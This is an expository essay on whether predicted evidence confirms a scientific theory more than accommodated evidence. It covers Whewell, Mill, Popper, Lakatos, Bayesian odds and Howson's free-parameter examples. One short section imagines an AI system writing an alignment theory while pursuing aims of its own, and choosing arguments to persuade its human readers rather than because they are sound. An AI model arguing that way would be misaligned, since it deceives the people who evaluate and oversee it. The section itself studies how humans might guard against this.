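# Novel prediction versus accommodation in confirming scientific theories

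## Predicting, accommodating and confirming

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted the evidence than when someone built the theory to fit it. Many people find this obvious, but a fair number of the philosophers who have worked on it consider it an illusion, or at best partly true and in need of much revision. The debate dates from the 1840s.

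Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, discussed the puzzle using two invented scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. In a simplified version of their case, both scientists end up with the same 20 measurements and the same theory. Penny wrote down the theory when she had only 10 of the measurements, then used it to predict the other 10 correctly. Annie had all 20 before she began, and worked on her theory until it fitted them. The theory fits the data equally well in both cases, and the puzzle is whether it is better supported in Penny's case than in Annie's.

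Most people are inclined to think that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if it was built to fit them. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, gives an everyday example. Two financial advisers can each explain the last five years of price movements in detail, but one published his account before the five years began and the other produced hers afterwards. It would be odd not to care which of them managed your money. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, add a scientist who secretly gathers her data, fits her theory to them, and then announces as a "prediction" that the same results will turn up. She has obviously deceived people. But if accommodated data support a theory as well as predicted data do, she lied only about the order in which she worked, and her colleagues have no reason to think her theory less well supported than she claimed.

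The argument for answering no is that whether data support a theory seems to depend only on what the theory claims and what the data are, and these are the same for Penny and Annie.

(There is a reason for using invented cases. As Barnes points out, any real episode in the history of science shows the evidence in only one of the two roles, so somebody has to imagine the other one for comparison.)

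A theory *predicts* a fact when it entails the fact, or makes it probable, and nobody used the fact to build the theory. A theory *accommodates* a fact when it fits the fact because somebody built or adjusted it to do so. Dellsén (2025) uses the terms in a similar way in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, and prefers the loose word "fits" to "entails" because a statistical theory usually gives its data only some probability short of certainty. Under these definitions, a theory can predict something that happened long ago, so a prediction need not be a forecast.

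### Whewell and Mill

The question grew out of a dispute about hypotheses. In the eighteenth century David Hartley explained sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and much else by vibrations in a subtle fluid that he supposed to fill the nerves, and he counted the number of things explained as evidence for the fluid. His critics replied, as Barnes recounts, that enough adjustment could reconcile almost any system, including Ptolemy's astronomy and Galen's physiology, with the known facts. Then in 1819 Augustin Fresnel submitted an essay on the wave theory of light to a prize competition of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied something absurd, a bright spot at the centre of a small disk's shadow. Arago tested this and found the spot. Like Hartley's theory, the wave theory posited unobservable things, but it had correctly predicted something physicists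 did not know. The English philosopher and historian of science William Whewell and the astronomer John Herschel took this kind of success to be what separates a respectable hypothesis from a contrived one.

In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858 edition), Whewell distinguishes two achievements. The first is to foretell new facts of the same kind as those from which the theorist started. He rates this highly and holds that such a coincidence "cannot be the work of chance", but the theories he credits with it include epicycles and the phlogiston theory of burning, both of which he knew were false. The greater achievement is to explain facts of a different kind, which the theorist did not have in mind, without adjusting the theory to fit them. He called this the consilience of inductions and claimed that no theory that achieved it had ever turned out false. One of his examples is Newton's theory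 of gravitation, which was inferred from disturbances in the motions of the moon and planets and then accounted for the slow precession of the equinoxes, known to astronomers since antiquity. The evidence Whewell valued most could therefore include facts that were already known, provided the theory had not been devised to explain them.

John Stuart Mill rejected Whewell's view that successful predictions carry special weight. In his *System of Logic* (1843), he wrote that they are good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar" and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them, a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Whewell recounts in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical* that Mill's book both borrowed from and attacked his own two large works, which had appeared in 1837 and 1840.

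Whewell compared the scientist to someone who copies out a long inscription whose last six letters are covered, guesses those letters, and uncovers them to find that he guessed right. Whewell thought such a person must surely have understood the inscription. Mill answered that if a reading makes sense of all the visible letters, there is already a strong presumption in its favour, and getting six more right adds little. Even a wrong reading that fitted everything visible would probably fit the rest too, for instance if the writer had given the inscription a double meaning. Mill granted that the agreement between light and the wave theory was no accident. He thought it showed that light obeys some of the same laws as waves in an elastic fluid, which makes one more agreement unsurprising, but not that the fluid exists. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill would not accept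 a hypothesis of this kind even as probable on the basis of such reasoning.

Mill's argument is better than Whewell's admirers tend to allow. Whewell ruled out chance and concluded that the theory was true, but Mill pointed out that a theory can be right about a pattern and wrong about what produces it. Physicists later gave up the fluid and kept the wave equations. But Mill's claim that the extra letters add little depends on how many letters are covered and how many wrong readings would fit the visible ones. If ten wrong readings fit the visible letters and nine of them fail on the covered ones, the covered letters matter a great deal.

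### Temporal novelty and use-novelty

Twentieth-century writers at first took the natural view that a fact counts as predicted only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. This condition is called *temporal novelty*, and its great merit is that one can usually check it by comparing dates.

It also implies, strangely, that a fact's power to confirm a theory depends on when the fact was discovered. Suppose a technician had taken Penny's last 10 measurements a week before she wrote down her theory and had left them in a drawer. The measurements would no longer be temporally novel, because somebody already knew them. But Penny would have done the same work and run the same risk of being wrong, so it is hard to believe that the measurements in the drawer would weaken the support for her theory. Barnes reports that most philosophers came to find this implication plainly absurd.

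The replacement was *use-novelty*. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, whether or not anyone already knew it. The idea came from a 1973 paper by Elie Zahar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zahar's official definition required that the fact lie outside the *problem* the theorist was trying to solve, but his main example was a fact the theorist had not used. Michael Gardner separated the two ideas in 1982, and most authors now prefer the second. Dellsén's explanation is that whatever is good about prediction seems to be equally present when the theorist could have known the fact but gave it no role in building the theory, as Einstein is often thought to have done with the long-known drift of Mercury's orbit. Use-novelty also gives the right result for the measurements in the drawer.

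(There was a third proposal, from Alan Musgrave, that a fact is novel for a theory if no rival theory explains it. Barnes sets this aside because it makes predictivism trivial. Of course evidence counts for more when nothing else explains it.)

Douglas and Magnus point out that use-novelty is much harder to check than dates, which are public. What a theorist used is partly in her notebooks and partly in her head, and she may not know it herself. Gardner worried that someone who knows a result may shape a theory towards it without noticing, so in practice the best available evidence that a theorist didn't use a result may be that she didn't know it. For unclear cases, Douglas and Magnus suggest treating the fact as accommodated and giving it whatever weight accommodated facts deserve. That's sensible as long as the weight isn't zero, and hardly anyone now thinks it is.

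### The objection from biography

Jarrett Leplin stated the standard objection to use-novelty in 1997. He wrote that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to affect how well supported the theory is, at least not in a way that could make them this important. If they did, a physicist deciding how far to believe a theory would have to study the theorist as well as the evidence. Barnes uses "biographicalism" for the view that facts about scientists' lives matter in assessing their theories, and he cites several philosophers who reject it rather heatedly. Gardner raised the practical problem that the relevant facts often emerge only when a historian opens the archives, decades after scientists have had to make up their minds.

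Barnes considers this a real paradox. The example of the two financial advisers makes predictivism look undeniable, but predictivism also implies that how well evidence supports a theory depends on the theorist's biography, which looks absurd.

The usual solution is to say that how a theorist arrived at a theory might be a clue to some other feature of the theory that does bear on whether it is true, much as a high temperature is a sign of disease but not the disease itself. This idea leads to the main division in the modern debate.

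### Strong and weak, global and local

*Strong predictivism* is the view that prediction is in itself better than accommodation. *Weak predictivism* is the view that prediction is a sign of some other feature that matters, such as a reliable way of arriving at theories or a theory that isn't tailored too closely to the data. Authors disagree about which feature it is.

An invented example shows how weak and strong predictivism differ. Suppose that theories with some good feature F are true 50% of the time, and theories without it 10% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of theories that predicted their evidence have F, compared with 40% of those that accommodated it. Finally, suppose that once we know whether a theory has F, learning whether it predicted or accommodated its evidence doesn't change the probability that it is true. Someone who knows only that a theory predicted its evidence should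 then give it a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If she knows only that it accommodated its evidence, the probability should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. But if she learns that both theories have F, she should give each a probability of 0.5. Weak predictivists expect the gap to close in this way, while strong predictivists must maintain that some gap would remain even if she knew everything else about the two theories.

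Dellsén doubts that anyone can substantiate the strong claim, since no current account of what justifies a belief considers how somebody first came up with it. The weak claim has far more defenders, who can answer Leplin fairly directly that biography matters as an indicator, like a thermometer reading. But biography becomes less useful as the evaluator learns more. Defenders of the weak claim reply that real evaluators rarely learn enough to do without it. Douglas and Magnus emphasize that working scientists never see all the evidence and all the implications of a theory at once.

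Predictivism also varies in scope. *Global* predictivism holds that prediction always beats accommodation; *local* predictivism holds that it does so in some cases. An example from Deborah Mayo counts against the global version. Suppose someone computes the average of every student's test score in a class and proposes the "theory" that the class average is that number. This theory is built entirely from the data, and the data support it about as well as data can support anything. Local versions have to specify the cases in which prediction is better. *Introduction Novel Predictions*, by Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, describes Samuel Schindler's version as both local and weak: predictions count for more only where they reveal that the theory has correctly identified how a set of facts is connected. Hitchcock and Sober's view is also local. On their account, Penny has no advantage over Annie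 if an evaluator can see that the two of them proposed the same theory.

An author can also mix positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Gardner was a strong predictivist about use-novelty and a weak one about temporal novelty. These positions are consistent. On this view, it matters in itself that the theorist didn't use the fact, and if she didn't know the fact, that is good evidence that she didn't use it.

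### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Much of the debate uses one piece of mathematics, which is easiest to handle in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The *prior* is how probable a claim is before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is how probable it is afterwards. Bayes' theorem then reads:

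**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true.

Suppose that before the last 10 measurements the theory has a probability of 0.2, with a single rival taking up the remaining 0.8. The measurements that came in had a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.1 if the rival is. The likelihood ratio is 6, the odds go from 1 to 4 up to 6 to 4, and the posterior probability is 6/10, or 0.6. The starting point matters as much as the ratio. With a prior of 0.02, the same evidence would bring the theory only to 6/55, about 0.11. (John Maynard Keynes, who dissented from predictivism, thought that differences in prior support explain its whole appeal.)

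Nothing in the formula refers to dates or to methods of construction. Penny and Annie have the same theory, the same rival and the same measurements, so both come out at 0.6. If prediction is to make a difference, the evaluator has to treat *how the theorist got there* as a further piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of its own. Write T for the theory, E for the evidence, and O for the statement that the theorist used E in building T. The predictivist claim is then

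**P(T | E and not-O) > P(T | E and O)**

or in words, given the evidence, the theory is more probable if the theorist didn't use that evidence than if she did.

To continue the example, suppose the evaluator thinks that, given the evidence, there is a 50% chance that the theorist did not use the last 10 measurements if the theory is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. Learning that Penny did not use them adds a second likelihood ratio, 0.50/0.25 = 2, which doubles the odds on her theory from 6:4 to 12:4, a probability of 0.75. Learning that Annie used them adds a ratio of 0.50/0.75, which lowers the odds on her theory to 4:4, a probability of 0.5. So predictivism is consistent with Bayes' theorem but doesn't follow from it. It depends on whether there is a good reason for the 50% and 25% to differ, and Leplin is in effect challenging predictivists to say what that reason could be.

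### Theories with an AI author

The same problem comes up when the theorist is an AI system. An *alignment theory* is a general claim about which training or design makes AI systems behave as intended, and why. Suppose that an AI system writes one and supports it with a persuasive argument. Its human readers may have good grounds for distrust. The argument may contain mistakes that none of them can find, or the system may have aims of its own and have chosen the argument because it would convince people rather than because it is sound. Reading more carefully does not help much if the readers' judgement is itself in doubt. Forecasts seem to offer a way around this. If the theory implies that a certain change in training will halve the rate at which a model misleads its testers, in an experiment that nobody has yet run, people can run the experiment and trust the result without trusting the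 system. But how far a correct forecast supports the theory is the predictivist's question again. The answer depends on whether the system had already seen similar results in its training data, which is unusually hard to establish.

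## Popper and Lakatos on risky predictions

Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, the text of a 1953 lecture, traced his views on prediction back to Vienna in 1919. Many of his friends there admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", especially for how much these theories could explain. Popper, who worked with Adler among poor children, once described to him a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler easily explained it by feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

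Popper objected that Adler's earlier thousand cases might have been no better than this one. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their courage, the first by daring to commit a crime and the second by daring to attempt the rescue. A follower of Freud can cite repression for the murderer and sublimation for the rescuer. If a theory fits whatever people do, their behavior is no evidence for it. In Bayesian terms, the theory makes neither act more probable than it already was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

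A defender of Adler could object that the example leaves out what a psychologist would want to know. Perhaps the theory, combined with facts about the two men's childhoods, would have ruled out one of the acts. Popper in effect replies by asking for a statement, made beforehand, of which behaviour the theory rules out. He doubted that analysts had ever agreed on what would refute psychoanalysis as a whole.

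Popper's rule is that confirmations count only when they result from risky predictions. A prediction is risky if, without the theory, we would have expected something that the theory forbids, so that the theory would have been false had things gone as we expected. Einstein's theory of gravitation ran this risk before the eclipse of 1919. Popper made the possibility of such a clash his test for science in general: a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. (He didn't think that unfalsifiable theories were worthless. He expected much of what Freud and Adler had noticed to find a place in a testable psychology one day.)

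Popper thought that some early versions of the Marxist theory of history, unlike psychoanalysis, made testable predictions, for instance about the character of the coming revolution, and that these turned out false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which removed the risk of refutation.

### Corroboration without probability

Popper called a theory *corroborated* when it survived a serious attempt to refute it. He denied that corroboration makes a theory probable, and he had a good argument that scientists shouldn't aim for high probability anyway. "Every planet moves in an ellipse" cannot be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because it could be wrong in more ways. It is also the more valuable claim for the same reason. A scientist who wanted only high probability would do best to go as little beyond the data as possible.

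Popper offered a formula for the degree to which evidence e corroborates a theory t:

**C(t, e) = [P(e | t) − P(e)] / [P(e | t) − P(e and t) + P(e)]**

Suppose that a theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and entails e. If e had a probability of only 0.05 beforehand, the degree of corroboration is 0.95/1.04, or about 0.91. If e had a probability of 0.9 beforehand, the degree is 0.10/1.89, or about 0.05. Risky predictions therefore corroborate far more than safe ones, as Popper wanted. But even after the risky prediction comes true, the probability of the theory is only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the theory is probably false despite being well corroborated.

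In this example the evidence raises the theory's probability. Popper would deny that evidence can do this for real scientific theories. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, reports Popper's argument that every theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence. If the prior odds are zero, multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, however large, leaves them at zero.

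Like Bayes' theorem, the formula gives the same result for Penny and Annie. Popper didn't think a formula could fully capture corroboration, because he thought evidence should count only when it comes from a genuine attempt to refute the theory, and the probabilities don't show whether anyone made one.

The problem with Popper's view is that people use theories to make practical decisions. An engineer needs to know how a bridge will behave next year, but the fact that nobody has yet refuted her theory of materials is only about the past. Wesley Salmon argued in 1981 that Popper gives her no reason to rely on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, concluding that Popper could not reconcile his advice to accept well-tested theories, even tentatively, with his rejection of all reasoning from past cases to future ones.

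Popper answered that relying on well-tested theories is not irrational, because we have no more rational option. This seems too weak. If passing tests gives no reason to expect future success, then relying on an untested theory is no less rational, and an engineer might as well pick either. Anyone who thinks that successful predictions should increase trust in a theory has to reject this part of Popper's view, whether or not they accept his rule about risk.

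### Ad hoc hypotheses

A theorist can always rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption. Popper called such an assumption *ad hoc* if the theorist adds it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently of that difficulty. He distrusted these assumptions partly because they don't make the theory more testable. He also thought they involve a kind of circle, since the assumption explains the awkward fact and that fact is the only reason to believe the assumption. But as Greg Bamford pointed out in 1993, this isn't circular, because the assumption explains the fact without being evidence for it.

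Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, distinguished three ways in which a modification to a theory can be ad hoc (ad hoc₁, ad hoc₂ and ad hoc₃). A case from physics can illustrate all three. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium, the aether, and that the Earth moves through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two arms at right angles and back, expecting the Earth's motion to delay one beam relative to the other, but found no such delay. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that bodies shrink along their direction of motion. At the Earth's orbital speed the shrinkage would be about five parts in a billion, just enough to cancel the expected delay.

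- **Ad hoc₁: the modification has no new consequences.** The contraction looks like this at first. Nobody can catch a body shrinking by laying a ruler beside it, because the ruler shrinks too. If the missing delay were the only observable effect, the hypothesis would be ad hoc₁.
- **Ad hoc₂: it has new consequences, but nobody has verified any of them.** If the two arms differ in length, the contraction no longer cancels everything, and the result should vary as the Earth's speed changes. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this variation and found none. Adolf Grünbaum concluded that the contraction hypothesis had been testable and was false. Lakatos also puts it under ad hoc₂. (Others have denied that this experiment was really a separate test.)
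- **Ad hoc₃: it goes against the spirit of the larger project.** Physicists could save the aether once more by supposing that moving clocks slow down, and later experiments confirmed the slowing. But according to *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002), Lorentz's theory still treats it as a coincidence that the laws of fields and the laws of matter have the same symmetry, whereas in Einstein's theory both follow from the structure of space and time. Someone who thinks that a good physical theory shouldn't need this coincidence may call the repair ad hoc₃.

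The last of these verdicts is the hardest to settle. FitzGerald and Lorentz had a physical reason for the contraction, since they thought that motion might affect the forces holding a body together as it affects electric forces. According to Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, Hans Reichenbach did not consider the contraction ad hoc. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* proposes that a solution is ad hoc when it falls short of a theory's explanatory requirements, either because no explanation backs it or because it doesn't diagnose the problem. This definition may explain such disagreements, since people who disagree about what needs explaining will also disagree about what is ad hoc.

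A hypothesis is not ad hoc under any of Zahar's three definitions simply because someone introduced it to remove a difficulty. For example, an astronomer who explains a planet's odd path by proposing an unseen neighbour accommodates the path, but she also predicts where a telescope should find the neighbour.

### Research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought Popper had underestimated how stubborn scientists are and how often their stubbornness is justified. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5. On a simple reading of Popper, they should have dropped Prout's claim, and some did, but the chlorine they were weighing turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights.

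So Lakatos assessed series of theories rather than single ones. A *research programme* has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters decide not to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Around it is a *protective belt* of other assumptions, such as those about the number of planets and the refraction of light in the atmosphere. When a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt. The programme also has a *heuristic*, a set of guidelines for making such changes, which is the "spirit" that an ad hoc₃ modification violates.

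If supporters can always change the belt, they need some standard for when a change is an improvement. Lakatos calls a series *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not. It is *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions also come true. If it fails on either count, it is *degenerating*. His own invented example shows the difference:

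1. Newton's laws, together with the known planets, give a path for a small, newly discovered planet. The planet strays from the path.
2. An astronomer adds an unseen planet that pulls on it, and calculates where this planet must be. A new telescope finds nothing there.
3. He adds a cloud of cosmic dust that hides the unseen planet, and calculates the cloud's position. A satellite finds no cloud.
4. He adds a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments. Somebody sends up another satellite.

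Every change predicts something new, so the series is theoretically progressive throughout. Whether it is also empirically progressive depends on what the last satellite finds. If the satellite detects the field, corrected instruments then reveal the cloud, and a better telescope shows the planet behind it, all three apparent defeats become successes. If nobody ever finds anything, the series makes no empirical progress. An astronomer halfway through the series cannot tell which of these will happen.

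Like Popper, Lakatos criticized Marxism, which he considered a degenerating series of theories. Early Marxism boldly predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. When living standards rose instead, Marxists added a theory of imperialism to explain why. They also added explanations for why the revolution came in industrially backward Russia and, later, why Russia and China quarrelled. Lakatos objected that Marxists devised each addition after the event and that none led to the discovery of a new fact.

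Lakatos moves too quickly on at least one point. A theory on which colonial profits pay for higher wages seems to imply that wages rise faster in countries with colonies than in similar countries without them. That is a new prediction, and by his own standards he should have asked whether it was true before calling the series degenerate. The case still shows what he had in mind. Both the astronomer and the Marxists are protecting a core they won't give up, and he judges them by whether they learn anything new by doing so.

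Lakatos conceded that a degenerating programme can recover, and that it is not irrational to stick with one as long as its supporters are honest about its record. His standards therefore give little guidance on when to abandon a programme. He also admitted that nothing in them links progress to truth. He wrote that this link requires a further principle of induction, without which science is only a game. Salmon found the same gap in Popper, but Lakatos at least says what would have to fill it.

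### Novel compared with what?

Popper's rule depends on what we would expect without the theory, but it doesn't specify what we would use in the theory's place. Lakatos at first required a novel fact to be unexpected. According to *On Novel Facts*, he later allowed old facts to count if a programme explained them in a new way. In 1974, Musgrave proposed using the best rival theory in the field for comparison, so that a consequence of a theory is novel if that rival does not also have it. By this standard, the drift of Mercury's orbit counts in favour of Einstein's theory because it does not follow straightforwardly from Newton's mechanics.

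This is close to what the likelihood ratio already measures, since a fact that the best rival makes just as probable doesn't help decide between the two theories. Like the ratio, though, Musgrave's proposal can't explain why anyone would prefer Penny to Annie. It can also conflict with Lakatos's verdicts. Lakatos gave the followers of Copernicus credit for predicting the phases of Venus, which the followers of Tycho Brahe explained only by adjusting their theory afterwards. Under Musgrave's criterion, the Copernicans seem to lose that credit once the adjusted theory is the best rival.

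### The null-support thesis

Popper and Lakatos were both drawn to an extreme view of accommodation, the *null-support thesis*: facts that someone used to build a theory give it no support whatsoever. Lakatos wrote that the only relevant evidence is evidence that a theory anticipated. (Strictly, neither of them thought that any evidence confirms a theory, so they held only half of the thesis in its usual sense.)

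Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that if a theorist builds known facts into a hypothesis, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so their fit with it is no evidence that it is true.

Colin Howson replied that this confuses an experiment with its result. The experiment could have had other results, some of which would have contradicted the hypothesis. The actual result either contradicts the hypothesis or it doesn't, and it makes no sense to talk of its "chance" of doing so. Howson also gave a counterexample, in which an urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket and puts it back, then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among the draws.

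Suppose 620 of 1,000 draws from an urn are black tickets. The hypothesis might be that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. If every proportion was equally likely to begin with, this hypothesis had a probability of 0.06 before the draws and about 0.95 afterwards. The data support it very strongly, and they are also the only reason anyone chose that range.

(There is a technical worry here. By the time anyone proposed the hypothesis, the result of the draws was already known and so had a probability of 1, and evidence with a probability of 1 can't raise the probability of anything. Howson's solution is to use the probabilities we would have had if we didn't know the result.)

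The reply succeeds because the thesis is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. The urn also shows where Giere went wrong. As he says, the hypothesis was bound to fit the sample, but it could still have been false of the urn. Someone who uses the same method on many urns, with 1,000 draws from each, will capture the true proportion at least about 94% of the time. So a guaranteed fit can still be good evidence if the method that produced it usually leads to true hypotheses.

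Howson chose a favourable case, however. Everybody accepted before the first draw that the proportion of black tickets in the urn stays fixed and that one draw doesn't affect the next, so only that proportion was left to estimate from the data. The total of 620 black tickets supports a value for the proportion, but it doesn't support the assumptions about how the urn works, because a total of 310 would have fitted them just as well.

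## Adjustable theories and the argument that timing adds nothing

Howson's urn example refutes the claim that fitted facts give a theory no support, but it doesn't show that they give as much support as predicted facts do. Carl Hempel raised the question of whether they do in 1966, with a case from physics that Howson (1989) recounts in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Johann Balmer constructed a formula to fit the measured wavelengths of some lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. The formula also generates other lines, which Balmer didn't know about. Hempel asked whether these new lines would have confirmed the formula just as strongly if they had been among Balmer's data.

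As with Penny and Annie, one can argue that they would, because only the theory and the evidence matter. Balmer's formula and the lines are the same in both histories, so it can't matter which lines he knew when he devised the formula. According to *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988), Hempel, Lakatos, Roger Rosenkrantz and Gardner all stated this argument, although Lakatos was a predictivist.

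Anyone who accepts the argument still has to explain why most people prefer Penny's theory to Annie's. Keynes and Howson each had an explanation.

### Keynes on prior reasons

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it, drawn from what she already knows. If the data then agree with the hypothesis, it has two sources of support, whereas a hypothesis proposed afterwards may have only its fit with the data. But if she was only guessing, Keynes said, guessing before she saw the data adds nothing.

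In Bayesian terms, the two hypotheses have the same likelihood ratio but different priors. If theories that make predictions tend to have higher priors, an observer will find that they turn out true more often and may attribute this to prediction.

Keynes concedes more than his tone suggests, because if prediction usually goes with good prior reasons, an observer who can't judge those reasons should trust predictors more. This is a weak form of predictivism. His explanation also doesn't quite fit Penny and Annie. They have the same theory, so an evaluator can count any prior reasons to expect it to be true in both cases. Keynes would have to say that people still assume Penny had better reasons even after being told that everything else is equal. This may well be true, but he gave no evidence for it.

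### A theory with ten settings

Howson's explanation concerns theories with a *free parameter*, a quantity that the theory leaves open and scientists fix using data. The explanation doesn't depend on what the theorist had in mind. Howson gave it in *Fitting your theory to the facts* (1990) and defended it in *Reply to Hudson* (2007).

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 10. Theory A entails outcome 7. Theory B has a parameter with ten equally likely settings, each entailing a different outcome. Each theory starts with a probability of 0.5, and the experiment produces outcome 7.

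The outcome had a probability of 1 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true, since only one of B's ten settings leads to it. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds on A go from 1:1 to 10:1. A supporter of B then fixes the parameter at the setting that gives outcome 7. This fitted version, B7, had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 before the experiment. The result refutes the other nine settings, so B7 now has all of B's remaining probability.

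| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of outcome 7 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| B, with any setting | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B7 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 |

A and B7 fit the result equally well, but A is ten times as probable. Nothing in the calculation refers to time, although the difference looks like predictivism because A predicted the result and B7 accommodated it. If outcome 7 had been common knowledge for a century before anyone thought of either theory, A would still entail it and B would still be compatible with all ten outcomes. Timing also makes no difference in Keynes's case of the lucky guess. If a supporter of B picks the right setting on a hunch the day before the experiment, her risky prediction comes true, but the probability of B7 is still 0.09.

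However, people rarely commit to a setting on a hunch. In practice, theories that make predictions tend to be like A and theories that accommodate tend to be like B7, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the adjustable parameter for an effect of timing.

A's advantage over B7 comes from its higher prior probability. Both made the outcome certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and A remains ten times as probable as B7 after the experiment. B7 started lower because B's prior of 0.5 was divided among ten settings. Howson's explanation is therefore closer to Keynes's than it first appears, since both rely on the fitted theory's lower prior. Howson adds a reason for the lower prior that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

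Whether the evidence confirms A *more strongly* depends on how one measures confirmation. Howson uses the increase in probability, which is 0.41 for A and 0.04 for B7. The ratio of the probability after the evidence to the probability before it is about 1.8 for both, so by that measure the evidence supports them equally.

### When the fitted theory wins

Howson also proved a more general result. Suppose the outcome is just as probable if the adjustable theory is true as it was overall. Then the fitted version ends up exactly as probable as the adjustable theory was at the start. And if A and B have equal priors, A's gain is larger than the fitted version's by a factor of 1/P(e), where P(e) is the outcome's prior probability.

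This needs a different example, because in the first one outcome 7 had a probability of 0.1 if B is true and 0.55 overall. In the new example, A and B each have a probability of 0.05, and further theories share the other 0.9. If one of those further theories is true, outcome 7 has a probability of 0.05. Its overall probability is therefore 0.1. When it occurs, the probability of A rises from 0.05 to 0.5, that of B stays at 0.05, and that of B7 rises from 0.005 to 0.05. A gains ten times as much as B7, as the formula implies.

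Howson thinks this result matches a common intuition that a theory adjusted to the data should be as probable as the unadjusted theory was before. The first example shows that the intuition holds only in special cases. B7 ended up with a probability of 0.09 in that example, far below B's original 0.5, because a serious rival had predicted the exact outcome.

Robert Hudson criticized Howson's argument in 2006. According to Howson, Hudson held that a predicting theory should never receive less support than an accommodating one. This can't be right if the predicting theory started out much less plausible than the accommodating one. If A starts at 0.02 and B at 0.98, then after outcome 7, A has a probability of only 0.17 and B7 has 0.83. B7 has also gained far more than A on Howson's measure.

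Building a theory to explain known facts does not always involve setting a parameter. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, suggests that people who belittle accommodation are thinking of a theory they already know is flexible enough to fit almost any result. In that case, he says, the result supports the chosen parameter values but not the theory apart from them. But Einstein designed special relativity partly to treat moving magnets and moving coils symmetrically, and Darwin designed his theory partly to account for the origin of species. Both theories surely deserved credit for succeeding.

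### Worrall's conditional confirmation

John Worrall, Howson's colleague at the London School of Economics, wrote in 1978 that the consequences used in constructing a theory "fail to count in its support". One of his examples was the drift of Mercury's orbit. A follower of Newton could attribute the drift to a cloud of dust and calculate the dust's density from the size of the drift, but physicists don't regard the drift as support for Newton's theory.

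Howson replied that this doesn't follow, because the drift may support the version of Newton's theory with a dust cloud of that density without supporting the theory in general. In the ten-setting example, for instance, outcome 7 lowered the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.09 but raised the probability of B7 from 0.05 to 0.09.

Worrall's later view allows for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a theory has a core, which often leaves some parameters open, and more specific claims that fix them. The core of the wave theory of light, that light is a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium, doesn't determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits and measure the distance between the bright fringes on a screen. If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 1 metre away and the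 bright fringes are 1.18 millimetres apart, the wavelength is 0.5 × 1.18 / 1,000 millimetres, or about 590 billionths of a metre.

Worrall holds that the fringes give only *conditional* confirmation to the resulting theory that light is a wave and sodium light has this wavelength. They support it only if the claim that light is a wave has independent support. The same is true of B7. If B is true, outcome 7 makes it certain that the parameter has the seventh setting. But the outcome gives no reason to think that B is true, and B7 can't be more probable than B.

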